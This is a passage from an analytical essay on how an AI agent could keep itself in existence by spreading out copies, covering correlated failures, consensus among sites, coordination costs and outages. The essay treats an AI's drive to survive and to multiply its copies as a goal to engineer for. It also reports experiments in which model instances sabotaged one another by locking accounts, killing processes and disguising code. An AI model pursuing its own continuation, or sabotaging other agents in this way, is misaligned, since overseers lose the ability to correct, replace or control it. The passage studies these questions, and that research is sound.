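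A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates for independent failures. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults that the tests exposed involved more than one program.

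Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification. They caution that the result might not extend to other applications.

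### AI systems that make the same mistakes

Exact copies of an AI system share every flaw in its design, so an agent might use different systems instead. Researchers have recently measured how much this helps.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. At least two of the others failed together on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

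One geometric error caused most of these failures. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several different AI tools. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

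Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, a useful gain, especially now that AI has made extra versions cheap to write. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have dropped to about 0.3.

Studies of other tasks find similar overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared wrong answers on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

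In a test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

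Forecasts show the same problem. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If N forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth only 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters and an unlimited number are worth five.

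Part of the agreement on multiple-choice tests arises because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models. They estimated how differently two models work by jointly compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the least diverse pairs and 0.086 among the most diverse. How much the answers differed in meaning had almost no effect on its own. If the relationship is causal, choosing models with different underlying patterns might remove about half of the excess overlap.

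These results come from models trained on much of the same human writing, so they don't establish a limit on how different a superintelligent agent could make its own systems. Greater accuracy can reduce joint failures while raising β. Suppose two models' error rates fall from 10% to 1% while β, the share of errors they have in common, rises from half to nine-tenths. Their joint error rate falls from 5% to 0.9%. More accurate systems are still safer, but a vote among them corrects a smaller proportion of their remaining errors. This weakens the Forethought report's suggestion to use majority votes among AI systems to keep their goals from drifting.

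### When more copies help

Sandberg and Armstrong show that correlation can be fairly harmless as long as some copies escape it. In their example, an agent has M copies, and a fraction r of them always survive or perish together. The rest fail independently. The correlated group counts as a single copy, so the chance of losing everything is

p^(1 + (1 − r)M)

To be as safe as it would be with N independent copies, the agent needs

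M = (N − 1) / (1 − r)

On the growing schedule described earlier, the agent had 15 independent copies after a billion years. If half of its copies always failed together, it would need 28 in all, and if 80% did, it would need 70. The number required would still grow only with the logarithm of time. Even if correlation forced the agent to square the number of copies, it would need just 225.

However, the agent must put its new copies where they won't fail together with the existing ones. If it expands by repeatedly building the same data centre in the same region, it adds only to the correlated group. A thousand identical data centres that all fail together, plus one that fails independently, give the agent only as much protection as two independent copies.

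A shock that destroys everything leaves no independent remainder. Let c be the yearly chance of such a shock. The agent's total yearly risk is then about pᴺ + c. If p is 10% and c is one in a million, six copies leave a risk of two in a million, seven leave 1.1 and eight leave 1.01. The number of copies worth having is therefore roughly

log c / log p

which is six in this case. If the agent could reduce c to one in a billion, it would have reason to keep about nine.

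Sandberg and Armstrong concede that in practice common-mode risks, including faults in the system that detects and replaces lost copies, are likely to dominate, and that expanding the backup scheme beyond a certain point brings no advantage. An agent that wants to survive therefore has reason to acquire a few well-separated copies and then to look for causes that could destroy all of them.

### How a capable agent could respond

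A shared failure needs a root cause, such as a flood or a programming error, and a coupling factor, which is Rausand and Lundteigen's term for the feature that exposes several copies to that cause. Common coupling factors are a shared location, design, supplier or maintenance procedure. An agent can prevent the cause or remove the coupling factor.

Different designs remove some of the coupling, especially if the agent chooses them deliberately. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over programs picked at random, but they note that two particular programs can fail on entirely separate inputs. An agent that understood its designs well could look for such pairs. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers search for common failure modes and change their designs to eliminate them, rather than relying on chance to produce diversity.

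Ordinary testing may partly undo this diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. For example, if all the versions must pass the same tests, the faults that survive will be ones those tests miss. Diversity has another drawback when the copies are minds. An exact copy of an agent has the same goals as well as the same flaws. A mind with a different design might avoid the flaws, but the agent would need to make sure it wanted the same things, which is the difficulty Salosensaari raised.

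Staged updates limit the damage from a new fault only if it appears before the update has reached every site. If an agent updates five sites one at a time, a week apart, a fault that appears within a few days disables only one of them. The other four can keep working while the agent withdraws the update. But a fault that takes a year to appear, such as a counter that overflows, will be present at all five sites by then.

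Isolation prevents a failure from spreading. A copy on a disconnected machine with its own power supply cannot receive a faulty command from the rest of the network, but it is also harder to check and repair. If such a copy failed at the same 0.1% daily rate as the other copies and the agent inspected it once a year, it would have a 31% chance of failing between inspections.

A proof of correctness can remove a root cause from every copy at once. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers, including inputs no tester would think to try. Writing such proofs by hand takes much skilled work, but a superintelligent agent could presumably produce them for much of its software.

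A capable agent could therefore eliminate whole classes of shared software faults. But a proof covers only the properties that the agent thinks to state. A program proven never to crash with a memory error, for instance, could still do the wrong thing. Specifications can be faulty too. Ron and colleagues found that the anti-missile specification was ambiguous about how to measure certain angles, and that programs using different methods disagreed in borderline cases. If a specification is wrong, a proof only ensures that every copy follows it.

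### The weakness in widely used cryptography

Cryptography is an example of a dependency that can remain despite all of these defences. It keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them. An agent with sites on several continents would probably use it to verify that commands and software updates were genuine. The sites could have different hardware, software and power supplies and still rely on the same algorithm, because they need a common way to communicate.

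In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of models they had not yet released had led each company, independently, to flaws in cryptographic methods now used online. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods and, according to the companies, "have always existed". The US National Security Agency warned of a "significant threat" to systems across many digital services, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

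A weak cipher shows how many systems that seem separate can rest on the same false assumption. It differs from accidental breakage because it does harm only if someone exploits it. Checking each site for faults would not have revealed the problem, because the machines would have been working normally. A proof that the software implemented its algorithm correctly would not have revealed it either, because the fault was in the mathematics behind the algorithm.

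The episode also gives some reason to think a capable agent could prevent such failures. Researchers working with advanced AI found previously unnoticed weaknesses in systems the internet relied on, and a more capable agent would presumably find more. Replacements were also already available. Newer standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Preparing for one danger therefore protected against another that the designers may not have foreseen. Switching still takes time. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, which they describe as several years ahead of their earlier schedule.

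### Causes the agent has not thought of

An agent might try to estimate β from its own record, without listing the possible causes. If a period would produce three shared failures on average, the chance of seeing none is only 5%. After a century without losing all five sites at once, the agent could therefore be 95% confident that β was below about 8%. Showing that it was below 10⁻¹² by the same method would take some 8 trillion years.

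A larger holding provides more data. With a million separate groups of five sites, a century without the loss of any group would lower the limit to about 8 × 10⁻⁸. But that limit applies only to causes that strike one group at a time. For a cause that would strike all the groups at once, the agent has still observed only one holding for one century.

The record of natural disasters is much longer. Rocks preserve traces of impacts and eruptions from far back in Earth's history, so an agent can estimate how often large disasters occur even if it does not fully understand them. The Forethought report argues that natural events big enough to threaten civilisation are rare, and that the main danger from them would be dust blocking sunlight for a few years. A well-prepared AI civilisation could survive this by using energy sources that do not depend on the sun.

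Distance and isolation also protect against causes that nobody has identified, because whatever happens at one site has to reach the others before it can harm them. They do not protect against flaws that the copies have shared since the agent made them, such as a design error or a false belief about mathematics. The agent cannot estimate how often such flaws occur from the geological record, and each new kind of chip, program or power station may introduce more.

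An agent could keep some sites running on old designs with a long history of reliable operation, so that an unknown flaw in the new technology would be unlikely to destroy everything. This protection is weaker if the old and new designs have something important in common, and the agent would have to judge whether they do from its own understanding of them. An agent that expands quickly with new technology has the least experience to base that judgement on.

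## Coordination costs and failures caused by the protective machinery

Distance keeps a fire or flood at one site from reaching the others, but it also delays every message between them. An agent that spreads out its holdings therefore takes on *coordination costs*, the time, energy and risk involved in keeping separate parts informed, consistent and working to one plan. Monitors, backups and automatic repair systems add to these costs and sometimes cause the failures they are meant to prevent.

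### Acting on old information

No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to go halfway around the Earth. A message to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are, and a message to the nearest star takes 4.2 years. A processor that performs three billion operations a second completes about 200 million of them before a message can reach the far side of the world.

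A site that needs approval from a distant site before each step can take about seven steps a second if the other site is on the far side of the Earth, between 30 and 240 a day if it is on Mars, and one every eight and a half years if it orbits the nearest star to the Sun. This limit applies only when each step depends on the last answer, because the site can send a thousand independent requests at once. A clever agent can also predict what its distant parts will do and plan around that, though its predictions are least reliable just after something unexpected has broken.

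The same delay slows repair. News of a lost copy in a neighbouring star system takes 4.2 years to arrive, and the data to restore it take another 4.2 years to send. By the earlier formula, two copies that each last five years on average would survive for about nine years with repairs this slow, compared with seven and a half without repair. To gain anything from dispersion on that scale, the agent would therefore have to create distant parts that can manage without it, including finding and fixing their own faults.

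### When a link fails

Links between sites also break. In 2002, MIT computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that if messages between sites can be lost, a system cannot guarantee both *consistency*, where every answer reflects the latest change, and *availability*, where every working site answers every request.

To prove this, suppose two sites keep the same record of who has claimed the agent's last spare transformer, and the link between them fails. One factory claims the transformer at the first site, and then another factory asks the second site whether it is free. The second site has received the same messages it would have received if nobody had claimed the transformer, so if it answers, it has to say yes, and the agent has promised one transformer to two factories. If it waits for the link to recover, the second factory gets no answer in the meantime. More intelligence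 does not help, because news of the first claim has not reached the second site.

The agent can choose differently for different holdings. It should make the factory wait for the transformer, but it can safely use a slightly outdated map of dust on its solar panels. It could also give each site its own stock of transformers so that neither has to request one, but it would then lose the savings from pooling spares.

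### Two copies that disagree

If an agent runs in two data centres and each instance decides that the other is faulty, as Neyer feared, a vote between them ties. Letting the original override the copy would break the tie, but Neyer points out that this is safe only if the original never goes wrong.

A third site is enough if faulty sites only go silent or make the same visible mistake to everyone, but not if a faulty site can send different messages to different sites, as Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Suppose site A sends B and C an order, either "expand" or "hold". Healthy sites must all do the same thing, and if A is healthy they must do what it ordered. B receives "expand", but C reports that it received "hold". C may be faulty and have misreported the order, in which case B has to expand, or A may be faulty and have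 sent two different orders. B cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to expand in both. If A did send different orders, C has to hold by the same reasoning, and the two healthy sites do opposite things.

With a fourth site, D, the three receivers can compare what A sent them and follow the majority. If A is faulty, B, C and D are all healthy, receive the same three reports and reach the same decision. If one receiver is faulty, each of the other two has two true reports against one false one.

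A counting argument gives the general rule. With n sites, of which up to f may be faulty, a site cannot wait for more than n − f answers, because the faulty ones may never reply. But the silent sites may be healthy and merely slow, in which case all f faulty sites are among those that answered. The healthy answers then number n − 2f, and they must outnumber the f faulty ones:

n − 2f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

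Tolerating ten arbitrarily faulty sites requires 31 sites in total, compared with 21 if faulty sites only stop responding. If every site must receive a message from every other, each round of a decision among 31 sites takes 930 messages. Digital signatures can reduce the number of sites required to 2f + 1 for f faulty sites, but only if messages arrive within a known time and the cryptography is sound.

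Hobson answered Neyer by suggesting three AIs that take a majority vote, or a cryptographic consensus protocol. Either would end the deadlock between two data centres, and an agent that already has many sites can easily add a few more. Voting works best on calculations, where all healthy copies should agree. Copies in different places learn different things, so they can disagree about a plan even when all of them are working properly. A vote finds the most common opinion, which may be wrong. Somebody also has to enforce the result against a site that has its own power plant and factories.

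Salosensaari suggested that an agent might prefer to run limited subordinates rather than full copies of itself. These subordinates would prove that their goals still match the agent's and shut down when their work is done. This lowers the risk of creating a rival, but a subordinate too limited to become a rival may also be unable to take over if the original agent is destroyed.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that closely resembled Neyer's scenario. Researchers told three instances of the same AI model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The instances soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that killed competing processes and disguised their own code as another's work. Because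 each instance had been assigned a different language, a simple vote on the language would have ended in a three-way tie.

Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after the copies had agreed to settle the matter with a speed test. This supports Ngo's trust in copies of himself, but only for the better models, and even Mythos 5 copies sometimes locked the other copies out before making peace.

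### Knowing what one depends on

Neyer argues more broadly that self-knowledge takes more work as an agent grows, which probably limits how far it can safely expand. An agent that underestimates what it depends on may destroy itself, while overestimating only leaves some usable resources untouched. Neyer suspects that working out where a complex enough agent's dependencies end is computationally intractable.

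In Neyer's graph, where every arrow means "needs", the calculation is easy because a computer can follow the arrows back from any part in time proportional to the number of arrows. Spare parts make it difficult. Once some parts can stand in for others, the agent needs to know which combinations it cannot lose together. Among 10,000 parts there are about 50 million pairs and 170 billion groups of three. Finding the smallest group whose loss would stop the agent is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Neyer may therefore be right about the worst case, but because of spare parts, which his graph leaves out.

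Engineers avoid the worst case by building in modules, groups of parts that affect the rest of the system only through a few known connections. If any two of a thousand parts might interact, there are 499,500 pairs to understand. Suppose the designer puts the parts into modules of ten, puts the modules into groups of ten, and joins the resulting ten groups into one system. If parts interact directly only within their module, modules only within their group, and groups only with each other, 4,995 pairs remain. For a million parts, the same scheme reduces the number from about 500 billion to about 5 million. The number of pairs now grows in proportion to the number of parts rather than its square.

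Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems that last have roughly this structure. The saving disappears if modules affect one another in ways the agent has not recorded, for example by heating the same room or ordering from the same supplier. An agent can look for such connections by experiment. Netflix did this with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down working servers at random, to see what else stopped. The method suits servers, which restart in minutes, better than it suits a factory that is the only one left of its kind.

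With modular design, self-knowledge therefore need not limit an agent's size. But the agent still has to monitor each new module, and an undiscovered connection is more dangerous when more of the holding relies on it.

### Accidents that safeguards cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have *interactive complexity*, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They also have *tight coupling*, meaning one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a control room light made it appear closed. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Perrow thought adding safeguards to such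 systems often made them worse, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that handle dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited constant training, workers checking one another's work and a willingness to let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

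The disagreement is hard to settle from safety records. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had done well, and a few safe decades cannot rule out the rare catastrophes that Perrow expected. The political scientist Scott Sagan therefore studied near misses involving American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The United States had never started a nuclear war by accident, as the Berkeley researchers would have predicted, but Sagan found many more close calls than that record suggested.

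One such failure involved a backup for the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. During the Cold War, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons circled near the radar so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if contact with it was lost. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. Its hydrogen bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion. If they had, and the explosion had destroyed the base, the loss of both the radar and the bomber would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

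In a 2004 paper about guards at nuclear sites, Sagan set out three ways redundancy can backfire. The first is common-mode error. The beta-factor model already allows for causes that disable several copies, but Sagan added that each extra part can introduce another such cause. In 1966, for example, the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate, installed as an extra safety feature, came loose and blocked the coolant.

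A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each of N copies fails with probability p, and each also has a small probability q of causing a fault that brings down all the others. The total risk is then about

pᴺ + Nq

If p is 1% and q is one in 100,000, the risk is about one in 8,300 with two copies and one in 32,000 with three, but a fourth copy raises it to one in 25,000.

People can also take less care because they expect others to catch what they miss, a problem Sagan called *social shirking*. If one inspector finds 90% of faults, two equally careful and independent inspectors miss only 1%. If both relax and each finds only 60%, together they miss 16%, more than the 10% one careful inspector would miss alone.

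The last is *overcompensation*, where people take more risks because they believe a backup will protect them. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA kept flying shuttles despite damage to the main seals in their booster rockets, partly because a second seal lay behind each one. On the cold morning of the launch, both seals in one joint failed.

A capable agent could prevent shirking by specifying how thoroughly each copy inspects, which no employer can do with guards. Overcompensation is harder to avoid, because it is often sensible to give up some added safety for more output. An agent that trusts its backups will run its machines closer to their limits, and this is a mistake only if the backups are less independent than it thinks. Speed both weakens and strengthens Perrow's argument. A computer has plenty of time to respond to a ten-second emergency that would leave a human operator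 almost none, but the agent's automatic safeguards also react to one another within seconds.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and software to other companies, failed for over fourteen hours because of a system that AWS had duplicated for safety. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down.

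Computers find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, by looking up its name in the internet's address book, the Domain Name System (DNS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly draws up new lists of addresses, and that other programs, called Enactors, put these plans into effect. Three Enactors run independently in separate locations, so that the loss of one does not stop the updates. The failure happened as follows:

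1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it. Unusual delays then held it up.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of the latest.
3. The faster Enactor started its clean-up routine, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's regional address with its own old one.
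5. The clean-up routine deleted this old plan, and every address in the live record disappeared with it.

The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand even though no hardware had broken. A single Enactor could not have raced against itself, but updates would have stopped whenever its location failed. Redundancy can therefore cause a failure, but this outage does not establish that AWS would have been safer without it, because nobody has counted the failures that the three Enactors prevented.

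Some of the protection worked. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, although the copies lagged behind, so they had availability without full consistency. But AWS's support site, which was designed to bypass a subsystem that failed to respond, locked out legitimate users when the subsystem returned invalid answers instead. The safeguard handled silent faults but not misleading ones, which raise the number of sites needed to tolerate f faults from 2f + 1 to 3f + 1.

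The outage also exposed a hidden connection between modules. AWS divides its business into regions partly to contain failures, but a defect in Redshift, its data-analysis service, made every region rely on a system in Northern Virginia to sign in some users. For an hour and a half, those users could not run queries anywhere in the world.

A capable agent could avoid this race. An Enactor that repeated its check at the moment of writing would have noticed the newer plan. Engineers also have software that searches a design for dangerous sequences of events. AWS had used such tools since 2011, and its engineers reported in a 2015 article that one tool had found a fault in DynamoDB's copying system that took at least 35 steps to appear. But these tools find faults only in the parts that someone has modelled, and even an agent that could model all its software would have to include the repair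 programs.

### Overload that keeps itself going

Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 in the morning, but more than four-fifths of the outage was still to come. During the failure, a management system had lost its leases on many of the servers that AWS rents out. A lease is a temporary record that the system is in charge of a server, and a server without one cannot accept new work. When the database returned, the system tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that its attempts expired before it could finish them. Each expired attempt created more work, and the system entered what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

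A fleet of servers can run for years without trouble and still be too large to restart. Suppose its lease manager handles 100 requests a second, and each request expires after a minute. If 5,000 servers restart and request leases at once, they all get them within 50 seconds. If 20,000 do, the manager serves 6,000 in the first minute, the other 14,000 requests expire, and those servers send new ones. If the manager still works through the expired requests in order, that takes another 140 seconds, and by then the new requests behind them have expired too.

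Nathan Bronson and colleagues named such events *metastable failures* in a 2021 paper. In these failures, the system's response to an overload keeps the overload going after its trigger has gone. Retries are a common cause, and automatic checks can be another. Later that morning, AWS's health checks began to fail on working machines because other systems had not finished setting up those machines' network connections. The checking system repeatedly took the machines out of service and put them back. This extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. Engineers ended the shortage by turning automatic failover off.

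The remedies are fairly simple. In the example, the manager could discard its queue and admit 5,000 servers at a time, which would restore the whole fleet in 200 seconds. AWS's engineers did something similar by restricting incoming work and restarting the managers. The company has since planned to limit how much capacity a health check can remove. It had no recovery procedure ready because it had not seen this failure before. A larger agent would face the same difficulty each time it grew past a size it had tested.

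AI agents can create the same kind of overload. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a limited job queue and had no other way to coordinate. Each set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117.

### Robust yet fragile

Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control theorist, argued from 1999 that systems optimised for known dangers tend to be "robust yet fragile". Their best-known example is a forest whose owner plants trees and leaves gaps as firebreaks. If the owner knows where sparks usually land, the best plan is to put many firebreaks there and few elsewhere. Ordinary fires then stay small, but a spark where few usually land can burn a large part of the forest.

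Suppose 99% of fires start in the west and 1% in the east. The owner can afford 100 firebreaks, and a fire in either half burns 10,000 hectares divided by the number of firebreaks in that half.

| Firebreaks (west, east) | Average loss per fire, as expected | Average loss if the pattern reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 200 hectares | 200 hectares |
| 91, 9 | 120 hectares | 1,100 hectares |
| 80, 20 | 129 hectares | 496 hectares |

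The plan with 91 firebreaks in the west does best against the expected fires but by far the worst if the climate changes. The 80–20 plan gives up a little on average to avoid most of the extra damage. Newman, Girvan and Farmer found something similar in the full forest model in 2002, where an owner who dislikes large losses can make disastrous fires much rarer. A cautious agent can therefore reduce its fragility to surprises by accepting lower output, provided it has some idea of how wrong its forecasts might be.

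Some writers go further and suggest that fragility can only move around and never disappear. They often cite a theorem that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945. It concerns feedback, where a controller measures a disturbance and pushes against it, as a thermostat does. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. A value below 1 means that the controller reduces the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that it makes it worse. Bode's integral is

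∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = 0

The logarithm of S is negative where S is below 1, so it must be positive somewhere else. A controller that cuts disturbances tenfold over a band one hertz wide therefore has to amplify disturbances at other frequencies. If it spreads the amplification evenly over ten hertz, those disturbances grow by 26%, but they become 3.2 times as large if it can use only two hertz.

The result holds for linear systems that do not change over time, are stable before feedback is added, and respond weakly enough at high frequencies. If the system is unstable to begin with, such as a broom balanced on a hand, the total is positive and the trade-off is worse. An agent would meet this limit when stabilising a power grid or steering an aircraft. But Bode's integral is only an analogy when applied to fragility in general, because the theorem does not cover stored copies, majority votes or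 the replacement of broken pumps. For example, adding a third copy of a file need not make some other fault more likely.

### What happens as AI teams grow

Teams of AI systems, now common, give some direct evidence on coordination costs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the previous one, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse wherever a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Mistakes spread much further in teams whose members worked separately than in teams whose coordinator checked the results.

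Teams can pass that 45% mark with a larger budget. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two models on building 50 web applications. At medium effort, GPT-6 Sol scored 77.6% alone and 84.9% as a team, but the team cost two and a half times as much. The other three comparisons showed no significant gain. At maximum effort, a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents cost $122 per application, compared with $24 for one agent, and took more than twice as long. Most of the extra money was spent on repeatedly giving every agent the same background information.

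Some of a team's advantage comes from using more tokens, the units of text that models process. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, a research team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% but used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance.

Cost alone is a weak guide to the best team size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the size of a programming team from 1 to 32 agents and found that the tokens used *per agent* were lowest at around eight. Total token use rose throughout that range, so smaller teams cost less overall. The experiment did not measure how the quality of the work changed with the number of agents.

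A study by the AI company Cohere measured results for teams that had to recreate 200 programs they could run but not read. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* reports that increasing the number of inexpensive helpers from 2 to 16 raised the score from 59.6% to 61.8% when the helpers investigated the programs, because each of them discovered more about the program's behavior. When the helpers wrote or tested code, the score rose with up to four helpers and fell slightly with more, because a larger team only divided the same plan into smaller pieces.

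In the largest of these experiments, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* had reported the first such proof, which took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. The larger team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, without a specialised platform or a researcher to direct it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of team size, because the larger team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 proved results from the earlier attempt.

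*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic told one agent to lead and the other 999 to help, and gave them a shared database and file store. Within ten minutes the leader had set up tables for tasks, plans, notes and finished work. It first assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement, then postponed 47 of the hardest statements and moved nearly all the agents to ten that seemed within reach. The helpers later began creating and claiming tasks without waiting for orders. One agent had earlier put the chance of finishing the most difficult part below 1%. About 750 helpers worked on that part, splitting it into 2,418 smaller problems up to ten levels deep.

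Mathematics suits this method unusually well. Each agent has an exact statement to prove, and a proof-checking program rejects anything wrong, so one agent's mistake cannot spread into another's work. The team was a modular system with almost perfect connections between its modules. The experiment also removed one apparent limit on size by giving each agent its own virtual machine. When all the agents had shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power.

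Work without such exact connections was much harder. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. As the teams grew, a smaller share of proposed changes reached the finished program, and the drop was steep for the older models. Two later models avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

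In another test, groups of four agents had to make a decision with the crucial facts scattered among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Better models coordinate better, as Ngo and Hobson would expect, but scattering the information still reduced accuracy. How that loss changes the best size for a holding depends on what each addition contributes.

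### Whether large systems grow rigid

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that large systems become rigid as they adapt to their circumstances. People keep modifying old software, for example, until each change breaks something elsewhere and it is easier to start again. Hanson sees a similar pattern in ageing organisations and minds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated human brains, he expects emulated workers to lose flexibility with experience and employers to replace them with copies of younger ones.

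A system can become rigid without any part breaking, so spares do not prevent it. Error correction would preserve the rigid version perfectly. If Hanson is right, an agent that had spent a million years adapting its factories, software and habits to one another might work flawlessly but struggle when it needed to change.

Karnofsky gives a partial reply in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He argues, as the Forethought report does, that a digital society could stay stable by restoring saved copies whenever something changed. Restoring an early copy of an agent would also restore its flexibility, though the agent would lose what it had learned since. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to remain. An agent with no rivals and a stable environment might stay rigid for a very long time without harm.

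The agent could also rebuild its systems before they become too hard to change. The second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that this may become easy for some kinds of software, since the team rewrote a huge body of work in just over a day and made it far shorter. But the team had an exact definition of success. Old systems often do useful things that nobody has written down, and a rewrite can lose them. Physical holdings are harder still to rebuild, because the agent has to keep the old power stations and chip factories running until the new ones work.

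## Physical decay and the cost of resisting it

Even a well-coordinated holding wears out, but an agent can keep its machines in order for as long as it has energy and somewhere to put the heat. A refrigerator keeps food cold in the same way, by using electricity and releasing heat into the kitchen. The rule that entropy, a measure of disorder, cannot decrease applies only to systems cut off from their surroundings, and an agent's holding is not cut off.

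People also use the word "entropy" for problems with very different timescales. Parts wear out, and replacing them takes labour and materials. Correcting errors in data takes a minimum amount of energy, however good the machinery. The universe may eventually run out of usable energy.

### How often AI hardware fails

Large AI training runs are a good source of data on breakage, because thousands of chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processors), work in lockstep and their operators record every stop. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributes roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

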